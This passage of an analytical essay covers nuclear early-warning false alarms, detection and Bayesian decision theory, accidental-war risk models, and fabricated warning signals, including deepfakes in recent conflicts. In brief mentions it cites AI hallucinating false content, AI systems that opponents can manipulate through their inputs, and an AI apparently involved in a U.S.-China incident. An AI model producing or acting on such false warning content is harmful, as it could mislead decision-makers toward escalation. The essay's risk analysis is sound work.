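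The Hawaii alert of 13 January 2018 also began with an exercise. During it, an employee of the state's emergency management agency sent a real alert to phones across Hawaii, warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Officials learned from the military within about three minutes that there was no missile, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Gulf News reports that the alert never reached the military's chain of command. The main lesson is that people may go on acting on a false warning long after someone else has disproved it.

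### How often alarms happened

Broken down by year, the NORAD conference counts that Marsh collected show how the workload changed:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
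| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold, but not necessarily because the system was becoming less reliable. Marsh gives three other reasons: NORAD was bringing more sensitive sensors into use, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The fall in threat assessment conferences to zero is just as hard to interpret, because after 1980, if a sensor site did not confirm a warning, NORAD's commander would probably look for a computer fault before calling such a conference. An error like the one in June 1980 could therefore have happened in 1982 without appearing in the last column.

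Marsh also writes that in all six threat assessment conferences, the sensor site showed no sign of a launch. That fits November 1979 and June 1980, but not October 1979, when the alarm came from the radar itself, or March 1980, when the missiles were real. These differences matter to anyone who calculates a false-alarm rate from the six conferences, as some models of accidental war do.

Her statement that no false alarms had occurred since 1980 depends on a narrow definition, under which an event counts as a false alarm only if a threat assessment conference was held. GAO (1985) told Congress in September 1985 that NORAD had worked on the problems behind its false reports but that false events had not stopped. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by its computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that there might be two or three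 such messages a year.

No comparable figures are public for recent years, most likely because of secrecy. Yearly counts could help an enemy estimate how sensitive the sensors are and how much evidence it takes to involve senior officers. Someone planning to fabricate a warning would want to know both. The military also has little reason to volunteer the numbers. Hart and Goldwater published figures for 1979 and early 1980 only because the Senate had demanded an investigation after widely reported failures. Even old records come out slowly. In 2012 the National Security Archive was still trying to obtain NORAD's full report on the November 1979 false alarm.

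### How close they came to a launch

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. The bombers had only started their engines, and sending them to attack would have taken many more steps, all under senior control. Brown assured Carter that there was no chance of anyone taking irreversible action on false data. But in its 1985 testimony, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

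Part of this disagreement is about what counts as close. A premature reaction could mean bombers taking off, which is much less serious than launching a missile. On whether a launch was close, the evidence favours Hart and Goldwater. In both 1979 and 1980, sensor data contradicted the displays almost at once, and nobody called a missile attack conference. Some later accounts make the events sound worse than the documents do. For example, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert in November 1979 (Kimball, 2019), but Brown wrote in his memo that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces.

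According to a well-known story, one false warning came within a minute of reaching the president. In his memoirs, former defense secretary Robert Gates recalled Brzezinski's account of a 3 a.m. call from Odom, who told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

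June looks more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and a chip turning zeros into 2s could produce a number like 2,200 but not one like 250. A National Security Archive headline also quotes Odom as saying on 3 June that he had monitored the previous night's conference call. If the story is accurate, an alarm that officers at the command posts soon recognised as false still nearly reached the president, because news of their doubts travelled more slowly than the alarm.

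The strongest reason for concern is that a false alarm could have come at a worse time, such as during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Officers might then have sent bombers into the air or gone further, according to the National Security Archive's summary of an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed American defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter after the November alarm that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

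Petrov's case is harder to judge, because less is known about Soviet procedures. He could not launch missiles himself. If he had called the warning real, his superiors would still have had to believe him and alert the leadership, who would then have had to order a launch either before radar could confirm the attack or even though radar had detected nothing. Waiting carried little risk, since five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal.

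If each of three further steps (acceptance by his superiors, a launch order and a failure to correct the mistake in time) had a one-in-five chance, the chance of a launch would have been 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the steps were not independent, because a leadership that expected an attack might have been more likely to get all three wrong. Petrov may therefore have prevented a dangerous alert, and possibly a war, but the popular claim that he was the only safeguard against a nuclear launch goes too far.

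### What survival can prove

None of these alarms led to a launch, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of the six threat assessment conferences had carried a 10 percent chance of a mistaken launch, the chance of getting through all six would have been 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Even a 39 percent risk per conference would have left a 5 percent chance. The details of the cases, more than their outcomes, suggest that the true risk was far lower.

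The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If one of the alarms had started an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write its history, so historians will tend to find no such war in the record whether the risk was high or low. The bias is weaker for a limited war, which many people would survive and record, so the absence of one is some evidence against a high risk.

The choice of cases introduces further errors in both directions. Governments can hide embarrassing alarms, such as the one on 28 May 1980, which the public did not learn about for decades. Writers also tend to retell the most frightening cases and leave out the hundreds that officers resolved without difficulty. Examining which safeguards were still working when each alarm ended is more informative than counting the alarms that ended well.

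### Whether a human saved the day

Brown and the two senators concluded from these events that machines make mistakes and trained people catch them. Much of this is true. Petrov doubted his computer, and the officer handling the Oregon alarm held back a call that the procedures required. But people also contributed to some of the alarms. A person sent the Hawaii alert, and human error may have put the test scenario into NORAD's system.

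Most of the people who recognized a false alarm had something to check it against. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers could compare NORAD's displays with sensor feeds unaffected by the error. If the 1979 test scenario had also entered those feeds, the same careful officers would have found no discrepancy. Petrov is the clearest exception, since he had to decide before radar could provide much evidence, and he estimated that he was as likely to be wrong as right.

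Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and wondered whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of erroneous data. Nobody knows, because every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, and an officer who dismissed them all without looking would also have been right.

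## The tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms

Warning systems operate somewhere between dismissing every warning and believing every one. An officer who dismissed them all would never cause a mistaken launch but would miss every real attack, while one who believed them all would catch every attack the sensors reported but also fall for every false alarm. Detection theory, which grew out of radar work in the 1940s and 1950s, describes the tradeoff between these two errors.

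### Sensitivity and the detection threshold

Suppose a satellite's computer scores each flash of heat by how closely it resembles a missile plume. Sunlight on clouds usually scores low and a real missile usually scores high, but the scores for both vary. A graph of the scores shows two humps, one for harmless events and one for missiles. Where the humps overlap, a score could come from either.

The error rates depend on the system's sensitivity and its detection threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the score distributions for missiles and harmless events, and it depends on the physics of the sensor and the quality of the processing. The detection threshold is the score at which the computer reports a missile, and people can set it anywhere. Missiles that score below the threshold become missed attacks, and harmless events that score above it become false alarms.

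If both humps are bell curves of the same width, the rates are:

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

missed attack rate = Φ(t − d)

Here t is the threshold and d the sensitivity, both in standard deviations from the centre of the harmless hump. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The table compares a weaker sensor (d = 3) with a stronger one (d = 5).

| Threshold | False alarms, either sensor | Missed attacks, weaker sensor | Missed attacks, stronger sensor |
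|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.02% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 69.1% | 6.7% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks detected against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a sensor along its curve, but reaching a better curve requires a better sensor, better processing or more data.

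At a threshold of 2.5, replacing the weaker sensor with the stronger one cuts missed attacks from 31 percent to 0.6 percent without adding any false alarms. Marsh's claim that nobody can make one kind of error less likely without making the other more likely is therefore true only when the threshold changes and the sensor stays the same.

The percentages apply to each of the many judgements the computer makes. At the highest threshold in the table, a computer making one independent judgement a minute would still raise a false alarm about every three days.

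### How the US military describes the tradeoff

SI 534-16, Strategic Command's missile warning instruction, reflects the same tradeoff when it states that tuning can change the rate of anomalous reports but never reduce it to zero. It also sets different thresholds for different users. Warning of an attack on North America must be unambiguous, while theatre warning, which covers shorter-range missiles in regional wars, follows a strategy called "assured" warning. Hayes explains that theatre commanders accept more false reports in exchange for the fastest possible report because the missiles arrive so soon. This makes sense if a false report usually just leads soldiers to take shelter unnecessarily.

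For theatre operators, a "mission failure" is a failure to report a missile that met the reporting criteria. A "false report" is a report of an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria, and the operator must immediately send a cancellation. In peacetime, operators must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing a button twice. During a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. Doing so saves very little time and removes a safeguard against accidental reports when they could do the most harm.

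The people who interpret sensor reports also have thresholds for raising an alarm. In 1941, an American radar station detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor, but an officer assumed they were American bombers he knew were due. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that watch officers who think a surprise first strike unlikely will similarly look for harmless explanations, and that earlier false alarms will make them more reluctant to declare an emergency. Setting a sensor to report weaker evidence may therefore reduce missed attacks by less than the table suggests, because the extra false alarms could teach officers to ignore it.

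### How likely an alarm is to be true

Error rates describe how often a sensor reports an attack when there is one and when there is none. A leader who has just received an alarm needs to know the reverse, which is how likely an attack is, given the alarm. Bayes' rule provides the answer. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, use it in this form:

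odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (chance of the alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of the alarm if there is none)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is. The odds before the alarm come from the prior probability, which is how likely an attack seemed before the warning arrived.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 270 years. A satellite system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises one false alarm every 100 days. Over 10 million days, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 0.1 percent of its alarms would be true, even though it almost never misses an attack.

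Suppose radar is added, and that it detects 99 percent of attacks and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 satellite false alarms. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 attacks that the satellites detected and about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. An alarm that both systems report is therefore about 50 percent likely to be true.

In a crisis, the prior probability might rise to 1 in 1,000 a day. The sensors work exactly as before, but the same alarms now mean something quite different:

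| Prior probability of attack that day | Satellites alone report | Radar confirms | Radar should have seen it but reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |

The last column shows that, in this example, when radar finds nothing, the probability of an attack returns almost exactly to its value before the satellite alarm. This holds only if enough time has passed for radar to see any missiles, and not enough had passed when Petrov had to judge his alarm in 1983.

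The content of an alarm is also evidence. Petrov's screen showed five missiles. If only one real attack in 100 would have started with that few, while satellite errors usually showed that few, his alarm was about 100 times weaker as evidence of an attack than an alarm showing a full-scale launch.

A two-sensor rule, which requires both systems to report before anyone believes the warning, raises the share of attacks missed from 1 percent to about 2 percent, because a miss by either system is enough to block the warning. That increase seems small compared with removing 999 out of every 1,000 false alarms, but the rule removes that many only if the two systems fail independently. If a shared computer fault made radar wrongly confirm one false alarm in 10, an alarm from both systems in calm times would be only about 1 percent likely to be true.

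The prior probability is the least reliable number in the calculation because nobody can measure the daily chance of a nuclear attack by counting past ones. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, treat probability as a degree of belief and acknowledge that with so little evidence the figures may be "fuzzy". In the example, an officer who thought the day was calm could conclude from the two sensors that an attack was 50 percent likely, while another who thought it was a crisis could look at the same sensors and conclude 99 percent.

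A crisis can also affect the sensors' error rates. If opposing forces disperse and test missiles, the system may have more real events to misread. An officer who raises the prior probability of attack because of the crisis should also trust each alarm a little less, which is hard to do in a few minutes.

### Why less time means more errors

Watching for longer can make a sensor more sensitive. If each look at an object adds independent evidence of the same quality, sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of looks. Suppose one look has a sensitivity of 1, and officers require the system to catch 99 percent of attacks. The false alarm rate is about 0.4 percent with 25 looks, about 5 percent with 16, and 25 percent with 9. Cutting the observation time by about a third, from 25 looks to 16, makes false alarms about 12 times as common with the same sensor.

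In practice, an observer can decide after each look whether to take another. In a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the observer updates the odds of an attack after every look. The observer reports an attack if the evidence for it is strong enough, dismisses the alarm if the evidence against it is strong enough, and otherwise keeps watching. To keep both error rates near 1 percent, the observer should stop when the combined likelihood ratio passes roughly 99 to 1 in either direction. Clear cases end quickly, which leaves the most time for doubtful ones.

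Some alarms will still be unresolved at the deadline, and someone must then decide on evidence that falls short of the test's standard. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models a similar choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a decision maker now or wait to learn more. The best time to alert depends on how quickly the situation is changing and how much time the response needs. The model also allows signals to be correlated, so that the analyst does not count two reports of the same fact as two pieces of evidence.

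Barrett and colleagues use a simple formula for how many false alarms are still unresolved at the deadline. If resolving one takes y minutes on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, then the share still open after w minutes is:

unresolved share = e^(−w/y)

If false alarms take an average of 3 minutes to resolve, 1.8 percent remain unresolved after 12 minutes and 13.5 percent after 6, so halving the decision window from 12 minutes to 6 makes unresolved alarms more than seven times as common.

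The model's estimates of the time available to decide come from earlier work. For an American president facing intercontinental missiles, the best guess is about 20 minutes if one kind of sensor is enough and 15 if both must report. Russia has about four minutes less in each case. For missiles from a submarine near the American coast, the best guess is a little over 3 minutes with one kind of sensor and effectively zero with both. If false alarms last 3 minutes on average, only 0.6 percent would outlast a 15-minute window, but about a third would outlast the one-sensor window for a submarine attack.

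These results depend heavily on the average time it takes to resolve an alarm, which Barrett and colleagues put anywhere from 1 to 6 minutes. After 6 minutes, 0.2 percent of alarms are still unresolved if the average is 1 minute, and 37 percent if it is 6 minutes.

The exponential shape is also doubtful. It implies that an alarm that has puzzled officers for ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. It is more plausible that most alarms are easy to resolve and a few are hard. Suppose 90 percent take 2 minutes on average and the other 10 percent take 12. The overall average is still 3 minutes, but 3.9 percent of alarms now remain unresolved after 12 minutes, about twice as many as before. Halving the time to 6 minutes raises that share to 10.5 percent, less than a threefold increase. Extra minutes help less in this version because the alarms that remain tend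 to be the hard ones. Barrett and colleagues say the exponential assumption needs checking against data.

### When a launch would be justified

Even a perfectly calculated probability does not tell a leader what to do, since that also depends on the consequences of each mistake. Let P be the probability that the attack is real. Let C be the cost of launching in error, and let B be the loss that launching would avoid if the attack is real. Launching has the lower expected cost only if:

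P × B > (1 − P) × C

Rearranging gives the rule:

launch only if P > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken launch and a missed attack are equally bad, the leader should launch when an attack is more likely than not. The probability of an attack must exceed 90 percent if a mistaken launch is nine times as bad as a missed attack, and 99 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

B is easy to overstate. It includes only what the country would lose by waiting, mainly the weapons that the attack would destroy and whatever they could have achieved. It does not include the people the incoming warheads will kill, because launching does not stop those warheads. Strategists disagree widely about how much the country would lose by waiting. C includes the deaths on both sides in a war that would otherwise not have happened.

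For bombers, C is much smaller because they can turn back, so it can be sensible to send them into the air on evidence far too weak to justify firing a missile. C is still not zero, because the other side may react when it sees them take off.

Combining this rule with Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be. If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as waiting, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 1 million in the calm example and about 10,000 in the crisis example. Satellite and radar reports together give a ratio of about 98,000. The same reports fall well short in calm times but easily justify a launch in a crisis, even though they are no more accurate then. Most of the difference comes from the leader's prior, the number with the least evidence behind it.

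The rule also assumes that the leader must choose now. Until the decision window closes, the leader can also keep watching. Further observation could change the decision, and waiting does little harm if forces can still carry out an order later. The rule therefore applies mainly at the last moment when the leader can safely decide, and a leader who applies it earlier gives up evidence and gains little.

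Standley and colleagues, at the US National Defense University, tried to use real numbers in a test of this kind. They estimated an 8.8 percent chance each year of an attack on NATO by multiplying the chance of a new interstate war in a given year (31 percent), the share of states in past wars that were defenders (62 percent), and the share of past wars that involved countries now in NATO (46 percent). They then fitted a curve to the death tolls of wars since 1816 to estimate how bad an attack might be.

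One analysis concluded that no achievable false alarm rate can justify launching on warning if the scale of the retaliation has no limit. It found that a launch could be rational if the sensors showed that the attack was limited. For an attack of ten missiles that could each kill at most a million people, it gives a required likelihood ratio of only about 6.

The first conclusion is more convincing than the second. The figure for the harm from not launching counts all the deaths in the war, including those that launching would not prevent. The required ratio is also low only if a mistaken launch would kill relatively few people. Under the paper's formula, a mistaken launch that killed 10 million would raise the ratio to about 760. Most of the wars behind the 8.8 percent figure were conventional, so it is a poor guide to the chance of a nuclear attack.

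### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to calculate how often false alarms would lead to war. Their results look very different, partly because they measure different things.

Marsh's estimate of about 19,500 years between coinciding false alarms was for intercontinental missiles. For submarine missiles, she estimates about 58,400 years, because the alarms must coincide within 9 minutes instead of 27. A shorter decision window therefore makes accidental war less likely in her model, which does not account for the possibility that haste worsens judgement.

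Marsh's result also depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. She assumed one a year, based on the six threat assessment conferences. Because two alarms must coincide, the expected number of coincidences grows with the square of the rate. Counting all 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983 would give about three coincidences a year. That figure is far too pessimistic, because many of those alarms would have come from the same kind of sensor or from real launches, and few would have matched in launch point and target. Marsh also assumed peacetime and left out sabotage and human error.

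Wallace, Crissey and Sennott concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986) that if the superpowers were prepared to launch on warning during a long crisis, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 percent of the time.

Under plausible assumptions, a 30-day crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing at least one alarm that is still unresolved at the deadline. At the 1983 rate, there would be about 21 conferences on possible threats in 30 days. If they took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve and the deadline were 12 minutes, about 3.2 percent would remain unresolved, so the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.968²¹.

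This is the chance of a dangerous alarm, and it equals the chance of war only if leaders always launch when they run out of time. Marsh criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for assuming that they do, and for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Her objection is strong, because a leader can decline to launch. But readers can learn little about crises from her own estimate, and Wallace and colleagues thought the danger lay in crises.

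*Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compares four American policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each, it proposes a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond to a real one, either because the command system malfunctioned or because the attack destroyed part of the forces. This is the right comparison for choosing a policy, since a rule that prevents accidents may also weaken retaliation. The weakest part of the paper is its analysis of how well the forces would survive, which Paté-Cornell and Neu call "very crude." If more of the forces survive than they assume, waiting for an impact is less likely to prevent a response than their model suggests.

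Barrett and colleagues built the most complete model of how a false alarm could lead to an American or Russian launch. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could produce that outcome. For instance, a false alarm during a crisis might outlast the decision window, and a leader might then decide to launch. The researchers gave each input a range of possible values and ran the model 10,000 times, drawing values at random from those ranges each time.

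They assumed that the most likely rate of serious crises was about one in 50 years, and that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They used NORAD's counts of false alarms from 1977 to 1983 and assumed the rates had not changed much since. They ran one version in which leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time, and another in which leaders might do so only during a crisis.

| Annual probability of launch on a false alarm | Median | Mean | 90% range |
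|---|---|---|---|
| Launch possible at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Launch possible only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The range is more informative than the averages because it includes both a fairly remote danger and near-certain disaster. In the first version, if the annual risk stayed at the median for 50 years, the chance of at least one such launch would be about 36 percent. It would be 1 percent at the bottom of the range and 97 percent at the top.

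Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how likely a leader would be to launch after a convincing false alarm. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues knew of no relevant cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. For calm periods they had one case, Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995, which lowered the average to 33 percent. These averages reflect a lack of data, and there is no evidence that they describe real leaders. If the true chance of launch in a crisis were 1 percent, the crisis part of the risk would be about one-fiftieth of what the 50 percent average implies.

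Because of the same method, reducing false alarms lowers the calculated risk by less than one might expect. The model uses the number of past threat assessment conferences that did not reach the president to estimate the chance that a future one will. With fewer past alarms, there are fewer such conferences, so the estimated chance of escalation rises. This rise comes from the estimation method rather than from how command posts work.

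Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, and that omitting many failure modes could make the total too low. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values. They also checked the model against history, but 37 years without such a war would only rule out an annual risk above about 8 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is too high a limit to test an estimate of 2 percent.

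Other estimates cover nuclear war from any cause. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimates the risk of a war between the United States and Russia at around 1 percent a year. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren considers crises, accidents and conventional wars, and finds that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years was above 50 percent, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 1 percent a year.

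The three estimates are closer than they should be, because Barrett and colleagues count only launches on false alarms and still get a mean of 2 percent. Either their mean is too high or the broader estimates are too low. The similarity also doesn't provide much support for any of the estimates, since Barrett and colleagues took their figure for how often crises occur from Hellman. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* recommends the approach that engineers use for nuclear power and spaceflight, which estimates the risk of a disaster that has never happened by studying the sequences of events that could lead to it. He admits that this approach is hard to transfer to nuclear deterrence. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, which nobody can do with a president's decision to launch.

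Barrett and colleagues also treat most of their inputs as independent and the timing of false alarms as random. A crisis could easily link the inputs by producing more alarms, leaving less time to resolve them, and making leaders readier to believe them. The true risk in a crisis would then be higher than an estimate based on separate averages. The researchers add that terrorists might deliberately stage an attack during a crisis. The timing would not be random in that case, or when someone fabricates a warning.

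## Fabricated signals and how they differ from ordinary false alarms

A fabricated signal is false data made to look like evidence of an attack or of the intent to attack. If people believe it, it causes a false alarm, just as sunlight on clouds or a broken chip can. Unlike those accidents, it has a fabricator who can choose its content, timing and audience.

Those choices can remove the clues that exposed earlier false alarms. The faulty chip of June 1980 produced missile counts that followed no sensible pattern, and in 1983 Petrov doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. A fabricator could show a plausible attack. A fabricator can also wait for a crisis, when leaders will find a warning easier to believe, while accidents can happen at any time. The chip's false counts went to several command posts, where officers compared them, but a fabricator could try to reach one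 person who has nobody to check the data with.

Some false evidence meets only part of this description. The designers of the test scenario that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 chose its content, but as far as anyone knows, nobody chose to show it to the command posts that morning. AI can also hallucinate, producing false content that looks true. A hallucinated attack might be very convincing, but it is closer to an equipment fault because nobody intended it. Unintended errors can still be dangerous. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that AI could help cause a war simply by flooding decision-makers with information. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes an incident between two nuclear powers.

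Fabricated signals are harder to prevent than ordinary false alarms. After the false alerts of June 1980, NORAD changed the format of its test message so that the same fault could no longer look like an attack. That kind of repair works on a broken chip, but a person whose first attempt fails can try something else. AI is particularly vulnerable because, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out, engineers have found it very hard to build AI systems that opponents cannot influence by manipulating the input.

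The number of past accidents is also a poor guide to how often people will fabricate warnings. Fabricators do face some handicaps, though, because they have to guess at secret procedures and investigators may trace the deception back to them.

### In front of the sensors

False data could enter at three places: the scene the sensors observe, the path from the sensors to the commander, and the context people use to interpret a warning.

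The physical events that sensors observe are probably the hardest part of a warning to fake on a large scale. A false attack would have to produce the heat of a rocket motor and then a radar track on a matching path. A real rocket would produce both, but few groups outside governments have large rockets, and warning satellites would record where it took off. Imitating an attack by hundreds of missiles this way would take hundreds of rockets.

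The United States also has separate sensors that detect nuclear explosions. These would be harder still to fool, because they look for a particular mix of light, electromagnetic pulse and radiation. War on the Rocks describes their chance of a false alarm as extremely low, though not zero. But they can confirm an attack only after a weapon has exploded, so a leader who launches on warning acts without some of the evidence that is hardest to fake.

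Real rockets have misled warning crews by accident, most seriously in 1995, when one was launched from Norway. No one is publicly known to have launched a rocket to imitate a nuclear attack. Armed forces prepare to deceive each other's sensors in conventional war, and AI Frontiers reports that forces in recent Chinese war games have practised for battles in which opposing AI systems distort each other's information about events. The idea that anyone has planned similar deception against nuclear warning sensors is conjecture.

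### Between the sensors and the commander

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 proved that computers and communications equipment can display an attack that no sensor has detected. It is much less clear whether an outsider could make this happen on purpose.

Cimbala and Lowther, in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, describe a "real fear" that an enemy could get into NC3 systems and either add false missiles to the warning data or hide real ones. They write that planting false information in command networks was almost impossible during the Cold War, and they expect the risk to grow as the United States moves NC3 to digital equipment. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* goes further and concludes that nobody can have full confidence in the information that digital systems provide. Both sources discuss what is possible, and neither gives an example of an intruder planting false signs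 of an attack.

Outsiders can't measure how hard it would be to fabricate warning data. In 1980 the main sensors fed four command posts directly, so someone who altered the data at one post would have left the other three with a different picture. Altering the data consistently at all four would have been harder, but the public doesn't know how much of that arrangement survives. The lack of a known case is also weak evidence that none has occurred, because a government that found an intruder in its warning system would have good reasons to keep quiet.

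An intrusion could cause a false alarm even if the intruder planted no false data. Chatham House's *Entanglement of Conventional and Nuclear Command and Control* discusses the nuclear policy scholar James Acton's argument about satellites and links that serve both conventional and nuclear operations. One side might interfere with them to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and the other might think it was preparing for a nuclear strike. The other side would then be drawing the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence of interference. Chatham House stresses that the scenario is hypothetical and that leaders can choose not to escalate.

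Fabricated information can also target people directly. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The project grew out of a concern that keeping a "human in the loop", so that a person makes the final decision, may not be enough if that person's information is unreliable. The report describes how AI and commercial data could help someone identify people who work with nuclear weapons and deceive them individually through their private messages and calls. The recipient might be the only person to see the false message, in which case colleagues could not question it. The report collects a range of expert views and does not show that anyone has done this to a warning crew.

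### The surrounding context

Context includes leaders' speeches, news reports, photographs, intelligence and social media. It is by far the easiest of the three to fake, mainly because of deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio generated or altered to show something that did not happen. Byman, Gao and colleagues wrote in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any actor in a conflict could imitate an opponent's political and military leaders. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, the security analyst Herbert Lin adds that language models take little expertise to use, so more people could try to fake context.

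*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes a fake 2022 video in which Ukraine's president told Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and a 2023 deepfake that led people to believe Vladimir Putin had declared a full-scale mobilisation. The second is closer to a fabricated signal as defined here, since mobilisation suggests an intent to attack.

Fakes can also go straight to officials. The Lowy Institute describes how someone imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to approach his counterparts. The Republic of Agora (2024), in a report on whether democratic governments should use deepfakes, distinguishes a narrow audience, such as a terrorist group's inner circle, from a broad one, such as a whole country. The narrow audience was important to the Rubio deception because a private call doesn't get the scrutiny that thousands of strangers may give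 a public video within hours.

#### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025. On 8 May, a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Its maker had spliced real footage from a news conference with fabricated content, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that Indian news outlets had published the supposed admission and later removed it. Dawn reported that some months later, Pakistani users shared a similar fake in which India's army chief appeared to admit losing six jets and 250 soldiers.

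Raqib Hameed Naik, who runs a research centre on organised hate and compiled hundreds of misleading posts from the conflict, told ABC News in *Misinformation war rages online amid India Pakistan tensions* that people mainly used these fakes to invent military successes and stir up nationalist feeling. A fake victory might push a government to escalate, for instance if the public demands revenge for a defeat that never happened, but it is not evidence of an incoming attack.

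Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) describes a potentially more dangerous fake, an audio clip of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which reportedly spread after India struck an airbase on 10 May. The claim comes from a commentary and is uncorroborated. There is also no public evidence that any fake from the conflict influenced the councils that control the two countries' nuclear weapons. However, AI Frontiers reports that Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them, though it does not name the occasions.

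#### The "dirty bomb" claims, October 2022

In the clearest case of a false nuclear claim reaching senior officials, Russia's defence minister telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts on 23 October 2022 and said that Ukraine was planning to use a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Russia's top general repeated the claim to his American and British counterparts the next day, and Putin repeated it later that week. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* points out that there was never any evidence for it.

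The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim almost immediately but could not tell why Russia was making it. American officials worried that the claim was a pretext for using a nuclear weapon. President Biden admitted on 25 October that he did not know whether Russia was preparing a "false flag" operation, an attack it would blame on Ukraine. The warnings stopped three days later.

Analysts still disagree about the purpose. The Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets believes that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance, and so to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while Russian troops withdrew from Kherson (summarised in Drollette 2026, *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*). CSIS's *Six Days in October* lists five possible explanations, including a threat, a distraction and a message to Russians at home. It finds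 that two of them fit much of the public evidence: that Russia was preparing to use a nuclear weapon, or that its leaders believed the story.

If they believed it, the claim was an intelligence error, but a lie would have looked the same to Western ministers. The ministers had days to respond, so they could reject the claim without first determining whether it was an error or a lie. According to CSIS, the United States responded almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy, avoiding military moves that a genuinely frightened Russia might have misread.

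#### The burning aircraft carrier, March 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. By 1 April, the news agency AFP had published more than 500 corrections of false information about it, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026). Between a fifth and a quarter of those corrections dealt with material that involved AI.

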